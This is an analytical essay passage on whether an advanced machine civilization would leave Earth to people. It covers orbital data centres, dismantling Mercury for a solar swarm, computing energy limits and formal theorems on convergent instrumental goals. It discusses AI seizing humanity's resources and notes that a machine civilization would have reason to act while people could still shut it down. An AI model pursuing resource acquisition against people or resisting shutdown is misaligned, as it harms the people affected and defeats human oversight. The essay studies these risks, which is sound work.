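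A barrier can also last indefinitely without being perfect. Suppose the chance of a disastrous failure is 1% in the first century and halves every century after that. The total chance of failure is then less than 2%, however long the barrier stands. If the chance stayed at 1% a century, the barrier would have only about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years. Ellen and Landry would therefore need to show that guards couldn't keep improving faster than the risks grew.

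Some human rules have lasted a long time even though breaking them would have been profitable. For example, many Hindus in India have refused to eat beef for well over a thousand years. That rule may have lasted partly because cows are useful alive. They give milk, pull ploughs and supply dung for fuel, and a family without land can graze its cow on other people's. People might have nothing comparable to offer machines.

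## Computing in orbit and collectors around the Sun

A machine civilization might leave the Earth to people, without their having to offer it anything, because space suited it better. Some orbits have almost constant sunlight and no weather, and the asteroids contain metal and have no inhabitants. Companies already want to put data centres in orbit, and their designs give a first idea of what such a move would take and what it would leave behind.

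### Google's and SpaceX's plans

*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) sets out Project Suncatcher, a Google research programme. The paper describes a cluster of 81 satellites carrying Google's AI chips, all within a kilometre of the cluster's centre. The cluster would fly about 650 kilometres up, along the line between day and night, where the Sun hardly ever sets. A solar panel there receives up to eight times as much energy in a year as one at middle latitudes on the ground. Neighbouring satellites would stay only 100 to 200 metres apart because they exchange data by laser beams, which spread out with distance.

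SpaceX applied in January 2026 to launch up to a million satellites, which it called the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", according to a notice from the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026). The FCC approved the plan on 25 November. In the design that SpaceX showed in June, each satellite would run 120 kilowatts of computing, about as much as one rack of AI servers, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026).

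A million of them would run 120 GW of computing, a little over twice the power that all the world's data centres used in 2025. That is only 0.6% of humanity's energy supply. It would raise humanity's rating on the Kardashev scale, now 0.73, by about 0.0003.

Very little of this exists yet. The start-up Starcloud ran a graphics processor on a satellite in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre*. Google launched its first prototype satellite on 1 October 2026, and later that month it ran an AI model and sent down a haiku. The satellite generates up to one kilowatt and can run only one of its four chips at a time, for about 20 minutes at a stretch, according to The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026).

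Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has promised a first launch in late 2027. The licence gives SpaceX until November 2033 to start, and requires it to have 100,000 satellites in orbit two years later and half a million by November 2038, according to Mathur's *Data centres in space*. Amazon's satellite business, a rival, suggested that the whole deployment could take centuries. SpaceX began launching its present network in 2019 and now has just over 11,000 satellites. At that average pace, a million would take more than 600 years. SpaceX is relying on Starship, its new and much larger rocket, to launch them faster.

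### Heat, radiation and cost

Although space is cold, a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it from large panels, because no air or water flows past to carry it away. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, calculates that one megawatt of computing would need about 5,640 square metres of solar panels and 2,500 square metres of radiator. On the ground, today's solar farms would need about 100,000 square metres to supply an average of one megawatt.

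Raising a radiator's temperature from 350 K to 385 K (77°C to 112°C) would cut the area it needs by almost a third, but the chips would have to be hotter still. SpaceX's design has 110 square metres of radiator that give off heat from both faces, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. To get rid of 120 to 150 kilowatts, the radiators would have to run at roughly 50°C to 70°C, and hotter if they absorbed much heat from the Sun or the Earth. That seems feasible, but no one has flown a computer of this size.

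Cosmic rays and fast protons also damage chips and change bits in their memory. Google's team put its chips in a proton beam and found no permanent failures at the dose they would receive in five years in orbit. Each chip would have about nine undetected errors a year. That rate hardly matters for answering questions, but a training run on 10,000 chips would have about ten errors an hour.

The main obstacle at present is cost. Launch prices run from $1,500 to $2,900 a kilogram, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space*, and Google's plan depends on a price of about $200. SpaceX's price has fallen by about 20% each time the total mass it has launched doubled. The price was $1,800 when its Falcon Heavy rocket appeared, and cutting that to $200 would take almost ten more doublings, or about 1,800 Starship flights. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think the price could reach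 $200 by about 2035. At that price, launching a kilowatt of solar power would cost about $810 for each year the satellite lasted, compared with the $570 to $3,000 a year that US data centres pay for a kilowatt of electricity. This comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellite.

Turyshev, who works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, includes it. Before counting communications and operations, an orbital data centre can compete only if

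(L + B) × m ≤ C,

where L and B are the costs of launching and building a kilogram of satellite, m is the number of kilograms per kilowatt of computing, and C is what a kilowatt of infrastructure costs on the ground. He takes C as $10,000 to $40,000 and m as about 40, which leaves $250 to $1,000 for launch and construction together. Even at Google's hoped-for launch price, a builder would have only $50 to $800 for each kilogram of satellite. Satellites have usually cost thousands.

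The result depends heavily on m. Turyshev estimates 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt. SpaceX claims about 14, which would raise the allowance to between $700 and $2,800. Google's figures for SpaceX's existing Starlink satellites imply about 21, so Turyshev may be too pessimistic about weight, but a Starlink satellite doesn't have to run computers at full power day and night.

Turyshev also finds that the link to the ground limits what such satellites can do for people. The satellites would suit jobs that need a lot of computing for each bit sent up or down, such as processing images taken in orbit. Machines that computed for their own purposes would need the link less, so orbit might suit a machine civilization better than it suits today's companies, whose customers are on the ground.

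### What would still come from Earth

An orbital data centre takes no electricity from a town's grid and no water from its aquifer. SpaceX has described the "infinite real estate" in space as a way around the opposition data centres meet on the ground. But the hardware would still be made on Earth. SpaceX plans to make its solar panels at a plant of about one square kilometre in Bastrop, Texas, and to buy its first processors from Nvidia. Musk wants to launch 100 GW of AI satellites a year, and notes that factories on Earth would first have to produce 100 GW of computing hardware a year, according to SatNews (2026). Production on that scale would increase competition for memory chips, even as moving data centres to orbit eased competition for grid connections.

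SpaceX's plan assumes launching a million tonnes a year and satellites that last five years, according to Introl, a company that installs AI hardware. If each Starship carried 200 tonnes, this would take 5,000 flights a year, or about 14 a day. Each flight requires closing airspace and often a road or a beach.

Fuel would be a smaller problem. Google's team expects it to cost about $8 per kilogram launched, which would buy five to six kilograms of methane and the oxygen to burn it. Launching a million tonnes of satellites would then use about 0.2% of the natural gas the world consumes in a year. The fuel holds about 300 megajoules per kilogram launched. A satellite as light as SpaceX claims would need about seven weeks of sunlight to generate that much energy, and one as heavy as Turyshev expects would need four to seven months.

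Because no technician can reach a broken chip in orbit, Google's team suggests launching spares, which factories would also have to make. A fleet of a million satellites that each last five years would need 200,000 replacements a year. If each satellite weighed about two tonnes, about 400,000 tonnes of old satellites would need disposal every year. Burning them up in the atmosphere would probably add several times as much material to it as natural meteoroids do. Much of that material would be aluminium oxide, which researchers suspect speeds up ozone loss. Factories don't need the ozone layer, but people and crops need it for protection from ultraviolet light.

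Usable orbits can also run short. Fragments from one collision can hit other satellites, and enough fragments could make an altitude unusable for both weather satellites and data centres. The band of low orbits with almost constant sunlight is narrow. Google's team thinks the band has room for terawatts of computing, a lot compared with the 19 TW humanity uses. But an economy that doubled every year would fill it within a few years and have to move further out.

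### Taking Mercury apart

The largest store of energy further out is the Sun. In a Dyson swarm, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, a vast number of separate collectors orbit a star and capture much of its light. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out how quickly someone could build one from Mercury. They wanted to know whether humanity could send probes to other galaxies, and found that the launches would need only about six hours of the Sun's energy output. The plan for Mercury appears in the preprint of *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) but not in the published article.

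In this scheme, solar collectors power machines that mine Mercury, electromagnetic launchers throw the material into space, and factories there turn it into more collectors, which power more mining. Most of the collectors would be thin mirrors that concentrate sunlight on a smaller number of power stations. Armstrong and Sandberg start with one square kilometre of panels on Mercury's surface. They assume that collectors turn a third of the light into useful power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material off the planet, that half of the material is usable, and that turning it into working collectors takes five years.

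These assumptions lead to very fast growth. Sunlight at Mercury's distance is about 9,000 watts per square metre, so a square kilometre of collector supplies 3 GW, of which 300 megawatts lift material. Throwing a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules. In five years, 300 megawatts can therefore lift about 5 million tonnes, and half of that, at just under 4 kilograms per square metre, makes about 670 square kilometres of new collector. After n rounds the area is roughly 670ⁿ square kilometres. Surrounding the Sun at Mercury's distance takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres, so

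n = log(4 × 10¹⁶) / log 670 ≈ 5.9.

Six rounds of five years make 30 years. Armstrong and Sandberg's own calculation gives 31 years and 85 days.

Starting with a larger area, a thousand square kilometres, would save only about five years. Faster factories would save much more time. If each round took six months, it would multiply the area only about 67 times, but nine rounds would complete the work in less than five years. The last round would use more than 99% of the planet, so Mercury would look almost untouched for most of the project.

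Heat is probably the weakest part of the scheme. If 1% of the lifting energy ended up as heat in the ground, and the surface had to stay below 1,000 K for the machines to work, Mercury would need about 130 years to radiate that heat away. Rock launched while still hot would carry some of it off. But the scheme also spends nine times as much energy on other work, such as breaking chemical bonds, as on lifting, and almost all of that work would have to happen away from the planet. Dismantling Mercury could easily take centuries instead of decades.

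The collectors must also avoid colliding. They need orbits at many different angles to catch light going in every direction, but only a limited number of belts fit around a star without crossing, as Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) explains. A swarm would have to steer constantly or catch only part of the light.

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people can eventually copy anything nature does and can automate any task. Their method, which they call exploratory engineering, is to work out what known physics allows without predicting when anyone will build it. They also mention a more cautious design by Freitas from 1980, a fusion-powered probe with 500 tonnes of copying machinery that would take 500 years to copy itself. Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme is good evidence that energy and raw materials wouldn't prevent a swarm, but poor evidence of how soon machines could build factories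 that need nothing from Earth.

### Which planets would go first

Gravity holds a planet together, and taking it apart means lifting every piece away from all the others. For a ball of mass M and radius R with the same density throughout, the energy needed is

U = 3GM² / 5R,

where G is the gravitational constant. Real planets are denser in the middle, so the true figures are somewhat higher.

| | Mass (kg) | Energy to take it apart (megajoules per kg) | Time the Sun takes to emit the total |
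|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid belt | 2.4 × 10²¹ | under 0.1 | under 1 second |
| Moon | 7.3 × 10²² | 1.7 | 5 minutes |
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.4 | 78 minutes |
| Mars | 6.4 × 10²³ | 7.6 | 3.5 hours |
| Venus | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 32 | 5 days |
| Earth | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 38 | 7 days |
| Jupiter | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 1,100 | 170 years |

Taking Mercury apart against its own gravity would require about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The Earth would require about 2.2 × 10³², which is about seven times as much per kilogram. Machines that chose material by how little energy it takes to extract would therefore use the Earth last of all the rocky bodies. Sunlight is also almost seven times as strong at Mercury as at the Earth. This is a reason to expect machines in space to leave the Earth alone for a while, even if they don't care about people. The Moon is less safe, because it is close to the Earth's factories and takes even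 less energy per kilogram than Mercury.

But the order doesn't show how soon machines would reach the Earth, or whether they would stop first. If machines had used up Mercury and their total use of material kept doubling every year, they would finish the Moon, Mars and Venus in about four years and need the Earth in the fifth.

By then, they would have enough energy to take the Earth apart. A complete swarm could supply it in about seven months if it used the same small share of its power for lifting that Armstrong and Sandberg assume. Heat would slow the work. If a hundredth of the lifting energy stayed in the ground as heat and the surface was at 1,000 K, the Earth would need about 2,500 years to radiate it away. The delay wouldn't save people, because the heat would kill them early on.

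A swarm of collectors might not need material from a planet. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed collectors weighing about 4 kilograms per square metre because they chose not to rely on new materials. Film of 10 grams per square metre would be about as light as solar sails already flown, and surrounding the Sun with it to collect all its power would take less than a fifth of the asteroid belt. Machines would then need the Earth's material only for other purposes, such as building more computers.

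### Needs that would still overlap

People and machines would compete most in the early years, when everything sent into space still came from the Earth. The more equipment machines needed to take with them, the longer this period would last. Freitas's 500-tonne package would fit on three Starships, but no one has shown that a package that small could make advanced chips, which today require thousands of specialised suppliers. If machines had to launch most of an industrial economy, they would need the Earth's mines and farmland for decades. Some machines might also stay on the Earth because it already has factories, as Ellen argues.

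People would also have the most control in those years. SpaceX will lose its licence if it misses the 2033 deadline, and governments could also refuse to allow launches. Once factories in space could make their own chips and collectors, governments could no longer stop them by refusing permission on the ground, but people would probably no longer be competing with them for copper or electricity.

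Sunlight would become a shared resource much later. A swarm inside the Earth's orbit that caught a tenth of the Sun's light would also block about a tenth of the light headed for the Earth, unless its builders left a gap. It would use about two trillion times humanity's present energy supply. The Earth wouldn't necessarily get much colder, because the swarm would have to release the captured energy as heat, some of which would reach the Earth as infrared. But plants can't grow on infrared, so behind a complete swarm the Earth could be warm enough to live on and still too dark for crops.

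The Earth's mass could be the last resource that both people and an AI civilization needed. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković argue in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a civilization with self-copying machines could use essentially all the solid matter in a solar system. By E = mc², the Earth's mass is equivalent to about 5 × 10⁴¹ joules, as much energy as the Sun emits in 44 million years. Taking the Earth apart would require less than a billionth of that energy. No known technology could turn rock into energy this way, but a civilization that had one would have good reason to dismantle the Earth, even if it had used every other rocky planet first.

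## An advanced civilization that uses less, or waits

A civilization would have no reason to take the Earth apart if a few power stations could supply everything it wanted. This may be possible for a civilization that mostly thinks, because today's computers use millions of times as much energy as physics requires. Such a civilization might also get more from its energy by saving it until the universe is colder. Both ideas count against the premise that a more advanced civilization uses more matter and energy.

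### The least energy a computation needs

Erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, which the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961. To erase a bit, a computer sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so the memory becomes more orderly. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total disorder can't decrease, so the surroundings must gain at least as much disorder as the memory loses, which they do by absorbing heat. The minimum heat, called the Landauer limit, is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat. At 300 K, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Refrigerating the computer doesn't help, because the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the colder chip saves.

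Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, does about 1.4 × 10¹² sixteen-bit operations per joule, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). An operation that turns two 16-bit numbers into one erases about 16 bits, which would take 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules at the limit, so the chip uses about 15 million times the minimum. The gap looks much smaller if every transistor that switches counts as erasing a bit. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) estimates that, at the historical rate of improvement, processors would reach the limit within 18 years if bits are counted that way, and within 59 years if a 64-bit operation erases just 64 bits.

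Ordinary chips will probably stop far short of the limit, because much of their energy goes into charging wires and a transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy to hold a bit reliably. Ho and colleagues expect chips to become about 200 times as efficient as the H100, though the true figure could easily be 40 or 1,000. The efficiency of graphics processors has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that rate a 200-fold gain would take around 21 years.

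The table shows how much computation could run on 20 TW, roughly humanity's present energy supply. Its figures are based on a brain doing the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common estimate that could be 100 times too high or too low.

| | Energy per operation (joules) | Operations per second on 20 TW | Multiple of all human thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 |
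| Human brain | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 10²⁷ | 125 |
| Best ordinary chip (Ho and colleagues) | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 6 × 10²⁷ | 700 |
| Landauer limit, 16 bits erased | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 4 × 10³² | 50 million |

At the Landauer limit, 20 TW of power could erase about 7 × 10³³ bits a second. Computation equivalent to all human thinking would need less than 400 kilowatts at that limit, about as much as three racks of today's AI servers. A civilization could therefore think far more than humanity does while using far less power.

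The rest of industry has much less room to improve its energy efficiency. Breaking the chemical bonds to separate a kilogram of iron from its ore takes at least 6.6 megajoules, a minimum that advances in computing can't lower, and steelworks use around 20 megajoules. Data centres are such a small part of Binder's automated economy that perfectly efficient computers would probably make little difference to its total energy use.

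### Computing without erasing

Computers can get below the Landauer limit by erasing less. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and outputs one, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three input combinations, and the gate has erased the information about which. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs, so the limit doesn't apply to it.

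Any computation can be made reversible. In the method Sandberg and colleagues describe, the computer stores every intermediate result, copies out the answer and then runs the computation backwards, which returns the memory to its original state without erasing anything. The computer still needs blank memory for the answer, and it must erase bits to correct errors.

Saving energy this way takes more time or more hardware. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, note that a reversible computer also loses energy to a kind of friction, which falls in proportion as the computer slows down. A machine running at a tenth the speed would lose a tenth as much energy per step, but a civilization would need ten times as many machines to do the same amount of thinking in the same time. Reversible computing could therefore reduce a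 civilization's energy use while increasing its need for matter.

### Growing inwards

In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), the futurist John Smart proposes that all advanced civilizations move into "inner space", meaning ever smaller, denser and more efficient structures, and end up in something like a black hole. A signal crosses a 30-centimetre computer in a billionth of a second but takes eight minutes to travel from the Sun to the Earth, so a civilization that valued fast thought would want its parts close together. Smart later suggested, in Centauri Dreams' *the goodness of the universe* (2021), that civilizations in these black-hole-like places might meet and compare what they had learned.

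Smart compares this process to the growth of an embryo, which follows a predictable course, so he would regard a civilization that stayed in ordinary space as a rare developmental failure. He predicts that a civilization's radio signals will stop once machines replace its biological minds, but astronomers have found no civilizations on which to test this. The comparison with embryos is also weak, because embryos develop reliably as a result of natural selection over countless earlier generations, and no one knows whether anything similar has shaped civilizations or universes.

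The Kardashev scale ranks civilizations by how much power they use. In his 1998 book *Impossibility*, the cosmologist John Barrow proposed measuring their progress by how small a thing they can control, as Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2023) recounts. The philosopher Clément Vidal added typical sizes to Barrow's scale in *The Beginning and the End* (2013).

| Barrow level | What the civilization controls | Size (metres) |
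|---|---|---|
| I | Objects of its own size | 1 |
| II | Genes | 10⁻⁷ |
| III | Molecules | 10⁻⁹ |
| IV | Single atoms | 10⁻¹¹ |
| V | Atomic nuclei | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| VI | Elementary particles | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Omega | The structure of space and time | 10⁻³⁵ |

A civilization could in principle rise on Barrow's scale without using any more power. So far, people's power use has risen as they have climbed that scale. Learning to split atomic nuclei gave them a new source of energy, and packing transistors about 100 nanometres apart gave them data centres, whose total electricity use has grown partly through the rebound effect.

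In *Black Holes*, Vidal (2011) combines the two scales and imagines a civilization that uses the power of a star and also controls space and time. He suggests that some X-ray binaries, in which a dense object pulls gas from a companion star, could be such civilizations. Astronomers can explain these systems without one, but his example shows that a civilization could shrink and still consume a star.

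Packing matter more densely saves space but doesn't reduce the amount of matter needed. A black hole with the mass of the Earth would be less than two centimetres across, but making one would still take as much matter as the Earth contains.

### Waiting for a colder universe

A civilization might also keep its power use low by postponing most of its activity. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković proposed this as a reason people see no aliens. They called it the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer.

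The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so a joule can erase more bits in a colder universe. Radiation left over from the Big Bang is now at about 2.7 K and cools as the universe expands. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that after about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a minimum of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K, because the accelerating expansion itself produces a trace of radiation at that temperature. Each joule could then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. Turning the Earth's mass into energy at that point would support more computation than turning the whole observable universe into energy today.

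No real machine would gain that much. Close to the lowest temperature, a civilization would radiate heat so weakly that it would need about 10¹⁷ years to shed the heat from erasing one bit. The same paper describes a more realistic civilization that runs at 10⁻⁸ K, which still allows about 300 million times as many erasures per joule as at today's 2.7 K. It would own the matter of a supercluster, a group of many galaxies, and run on about 10 GW, the output of a very large power station. It would rate 0.4 on the Kardashev scale by Sagan's formula, well below humanity's 0.73.

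### Why waiting may gain nothing

Charles Bennett, a founder of the theory of reversible computing, and his co-authors, the economist Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel, think the original calculation of the gain from waiting is wrong. It assumes that a computer must send its disorder into the background radiation. But the universe today is full of things at different temperatures, which provide many other places to put that disorder.

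For example, a heat engine running between a hot block of metal and a cold one can power a machine that erases bits and passes their disorder to the cold block. It can continue until the blocks reach the same temperature. With ideal machinery, the number of bits it can erase is

N = (S_max − S) / (k ln 2),

where S is the disorder (entropy) of the two blocks at the start and S_max is the most they could have with the same total energy. The temperature of the background radiation doesn't appear in the formula. The blocks can therefore erase as many bits today as in a trillion years.

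According to Bennett and colleagues, waiting becomes worthwhile only after a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every temperature difference and other source of usable energy in it. Even then, it could build an insulated box around some of the background radiation and use that as another cold block. It could repeat this as long as it could find matter for more boxes. The universe's cooling would therefore give it an extra reason to take control of matter, including matter with no usable energy left.

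This reply is convincing for a civilization with nearly perfect machines, but one that had to release much of its waste heat into open space would still gain something by waiting. Both calculations also treat the background radiation as an unlimited store of heat with a falling temperature, and Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that a more realistic model of the expanding universe might overturn both results. Still, waiting now looks like a much weaker reason to expect an advanced civilization to use little energy.

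### The matter that computers are made of

Even a computer that uses almost no energy has to be made of something. In *On Eating the Sun*, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor argues that a civilization would need much more energy as material for its computers than as power to run them, counting matter as energy by E = mc². A computer can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where E is all its energy, including its mass, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Its maximum memory also increases with its energy. The Sun contains nearly all the mass within four light years, so Taylor expects highly advanced AI to turn at least half of it into machines and fuel, probably within 10,000 years.

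The limit she uses also shows how much computing a civilization could do with very little matter. One kilogram could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, roughly 10²⁵ times all human thinking. A computer that reached this limit would be a ball of plasma at hundreds of millions of degrees, so practical machines would need far more mass to do the same computing. But ordinary solid matter could store about one bit per atom. At that density, the roughly 200 zettabytes of digital data people create in a year would fit in about 75 grams of silicon. Only a civilization with an almost unlimited demand for computing would need the Sun's mass.

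Taking the Sun apart would also require about 2.3 × 10⁴¹ joules to overcome its gravity, by the formula for a ball of uniform density. The Sun gives off that much energy in about 20 million years, so doing the work in 10,000 years would take about 2,000 times its power. Fusing a few ten-thousandths of the Sun's hydrogen could supply the energy, so the plan is physically possible. But if 1% of the energy escaped as heat, that heat would be about twenty times the Sun's current output, and people on Earth would die early in the project.

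Taylor thinks competing AIs would have a strong reason to use the Sun quickly, because whoever had more machines would have an advantage. She accepts that a civilization acting as one might be more cautious about steps that are hard to reverse, but she still expects it to use the Sun, since it could later turn the resulting machines into others. Figures from Sandberg and colleagues suggest, however, that such a civilization would lose little matter by waiting, because a star like the Sun loses only about 0.07% of its mass by shining throughout its life. But shining also uses up the star's hydrogen, which is fusion fuel, so a civilization that couldn't turn mass directly into energy might want to stop the star from burning it.

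### Taking control before waiting

A computer can go on using the same matter for a very long time after it is built. A civilization could therefore own every planet around a star and still use little new matter or energy. People could lose the Earth to such a civilization even if it used less power than they do.

The aestivation hypothesis includes this kind of expansion: an early civilization spreads out to secure raw materials and only then becomes inactive. It would do best to claim matter as fast as it could and use it later, because waiting reduces how much it can reach but increases the work it gets from each joule. Soares estimates that by waiting a year to expand, a civilization might lose about a billionth of everything it could ever reach. Under the hypothesis's assumptions, waiting a year to compute would increase the work it got from each joule by less than a ten-billionth.

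It would also have to guard the resources it had claimed. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that it would leave automatic systems running to stop newcomers from using them up, for example by banning self-copying probes that could settle other stars. People might still be able to live on the Earth, because they would use so little. If humanity used 20 TW for a billion years, the total energy would be equivalent to about 7 billion tonnes of matter, roughly a trillionth of the Earth's mass. Most of it could come from sunlight that the sleeping civilization was letting escape anyway. The civilization would have much more reason to stop people from leaving the Solar System than to take their farms.

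People would first have to survive the expansion. Sandberg and colleagues say that waiting makes sense only for a civilization that has dealt with the urgent threats to its survival. A young machine civilization with rivals, or with people still able to shut it down, would have reason to use energy immediately, while it shared the Earth's mines and power stations with people.

### What efficiency changes

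Better computers would reduce the energy used per thought. Total use would fall only if demand for thinking grew more slowly than efficiency improved, as it might for machines with limited goals or for people who had all the computing they wanted. Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) points out that economic growth is now tied to growth in computing, so ending that growth would require a different kind of economy.

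If demand kept growing, efficiency would mainly delay the increase in energy use. If machines did twice as much thinking every year, a 200-fold improvement in chip efficiency would keep their computing within its original power supply for less than eight years. Reaching the Landauer limit, a 15-million-fold improvement, would keep it there for about 24 years. Reversible computing could extend that period, but the civilization would need more and more hardware, and making it would take metal and energy from the same mines and power stations as everything else.

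## An agent indifferent to people: would it leave the Earth its sunlight?

A civilization that keeps wanting more hardware may eventually want all of the Sun's light, including the one part in two billion that falls on the Earth. Whether it would take that light from people depends on its goals. The simplest case is an indifferent agent, which wants neither to harm people nor to spare them because its goals give no weight to what happens where people live.

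### A model with regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, work out what an agent indifferent to people would do. They wrote partly to answer the physicist Frank Tipler, who had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone.

Their universe consists of n regions. Each region i has a state sᵢ, which might record how much forest and how many cities the region has. At each time step, the agent chooses an action for each region. That action and the region's current state determine the region's next state.

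The agent also has a stock of resources, such as energy, metal, and techniques or spacecraft that let it reach new regions. Before it acts, it divides the stock among the regions, and what it can do in each region depends on the resources assigned there. Its actions may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. Regions affect one another only through this shared stock.

The agent's goals take the form of a utility function that adds up a separate score for each region:

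U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Of all the plans it could carry out, the agent picks one whose final state has the highest total utility. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is the same whatever state the region is in, so anything it does there serves its goals elsewhere.

The key idea is a "cheap lunch", a plan for one region that returns everything it uses and, at some point, brings in something new. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of making solar panels, which takes energy at first and returns it later. Their definition requires every step to return what it used, so a solar panel qualifies only if building it and recovering the energy count as one long step. A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's other plans if it uses only resources that those plans leave idle.

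### The three theorems

Let h be the region where people live.

By Theorem 1, if an agent is indifferent to h and a cheap lunch in h is compatible with one of its best plans, then at least one of its best plans involves gathering resources in h. The agent can add the cheap lunch to the compatible plan. It borrows only idle resources and returns them, so everything elsewhere goes as before, and the changes in h don't affect the total. The new plan is therefore exactly as good as the old one. This shows only that the agent might gather resources in h, since a plan that leaves h alone may be equally good.

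Theorem 2 adds the condition that the resources are useful. Let u be the highest utility the agent can get outside h without taking anything from h. Suppose that what it gains from a cheap lunch in h would let it follow a better plan elsewhere, b, so that

U(b) > u.

Every one of the agent's best plans then gathers resources in h. A plan that takes nothing from h yields at most u elsewhere, while plan b yields more than u elsewhere. Since h adds the same constant to the value of both plans, b is better overall.

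Theorem 3 covers an agent that cares about h to some degree. Let Δ be the difference between the highest and the lowest score it could give to the state of h. Every best plan still gathers resources in h if

U(b) − u > Δ.

At worst, taking the resources changes h from the state the agent likes best to the one it likes least, a loss of Δ. If the agent gains more than Δ elsewhere, it is still better off taking them.

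The proofs take a few lines each, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds the idea obvious. The theorems are weaker than the paper's word "seize" suggests, since an agent that picked up one stone in a desert, or bought a tonne of copper, would satisfy them. The paper uses a toy example to show an agent stripping a region bare.

### The Bit Universe, worked by hand

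In the Bit Universe, every region is a row of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for matter too disordered to use. In each region the agent can burn one bit per time step, which permanently turns a 0 or a 1 into X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. A region's score is its number of 1s multiplied by a weight w, which expresses how much the agent cares about that region.

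In a simple example, two regions have two bits each. The machine region starts as 00 and has a weight of 1. The human region starts as 10, which the people there prefer, and has a weight of w.

If w is zero, the agent burns one of the people's bits in the first step. In the second step, it burns the other and uses a unit of energy to turn one machine bit into a 1. In the third, it uses another unit to turn the second machine bit into a 1. The machine region ends as 11, the human region ends as XX, and the agent scores 2. If it had left the people's bits alone, it would have needed to burn one of its own bits to change the other, and would have scored 1.

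| Plan | Machine region | Human region | Score | w = 0 | w = 0.1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave people alone | X1 | 10 | 1 + w | 1 | 1.1 | 3 |
| Burn both of their bits | 11 | XX | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Burn a machine bit to change theirs | 0X | 11 | 2w | 0 | 0.2 | 4 |

With a weight of 0.1, the agent still burns everything the people have, because it loses 0.1 in their region and gains 1 in its own. This plan is best for every weight below 1. Above 1, the agent sacrifices a machine bit to turn the people's 10 into 11, which isn't what they wanted either. Leaving them alone is never better than both other plans. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach the same conclusion in their general version, that an agent that cares about a region remakes it to suit its own preferences, which are unlikely to match those of the people living there.

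The example also shows that Theorem 3 can understate the danger. Here Δ is 2w, the difference between 11 and XX, and the gain is 1, so the theorem's guarantee that the agent takes resources applies only when w is below 0.5. The agent actually takes them for w up to 1, because the region had only one 1 to lose.

Scarcity matters just as much. If a third region held two bits that nobody cares about, the agent could burn those instead and still score 2 in its own region. It would then gain nothing by harming people, so any weight above zero would be enough for it to preserve their 1. If the machine region had started as 11, an agent with a weight of zero would have had no use for more energy.

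### Which assumptions carry the result

The theorems assume that gathering resources yields at least as much as it uses up. That would no longer hold if people destroyed the machines that came for their land. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that trade may be the easiest way to get resources from people while machines are not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that extra options can never lower the best result an agent could achieve, as long as acquiring them uses up nothing. But acquiring resources takes time and can provoke a response, so they conclude that resources are valuable for some objectives in some environments. They add that an ideal agent's incentive to gather resources doesn't show that a trained system will notice that incentive or act on it. Their caution applies well to the next few decades,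 but less well to machines that have surrounded the Sun, because people could hardly resist such machines.

The model is too optimistic because it divides the universe into separate regions, in which a region the agent ignores stays as it was. A real machine civilization could ignore the Earth and still overheat or shade it.

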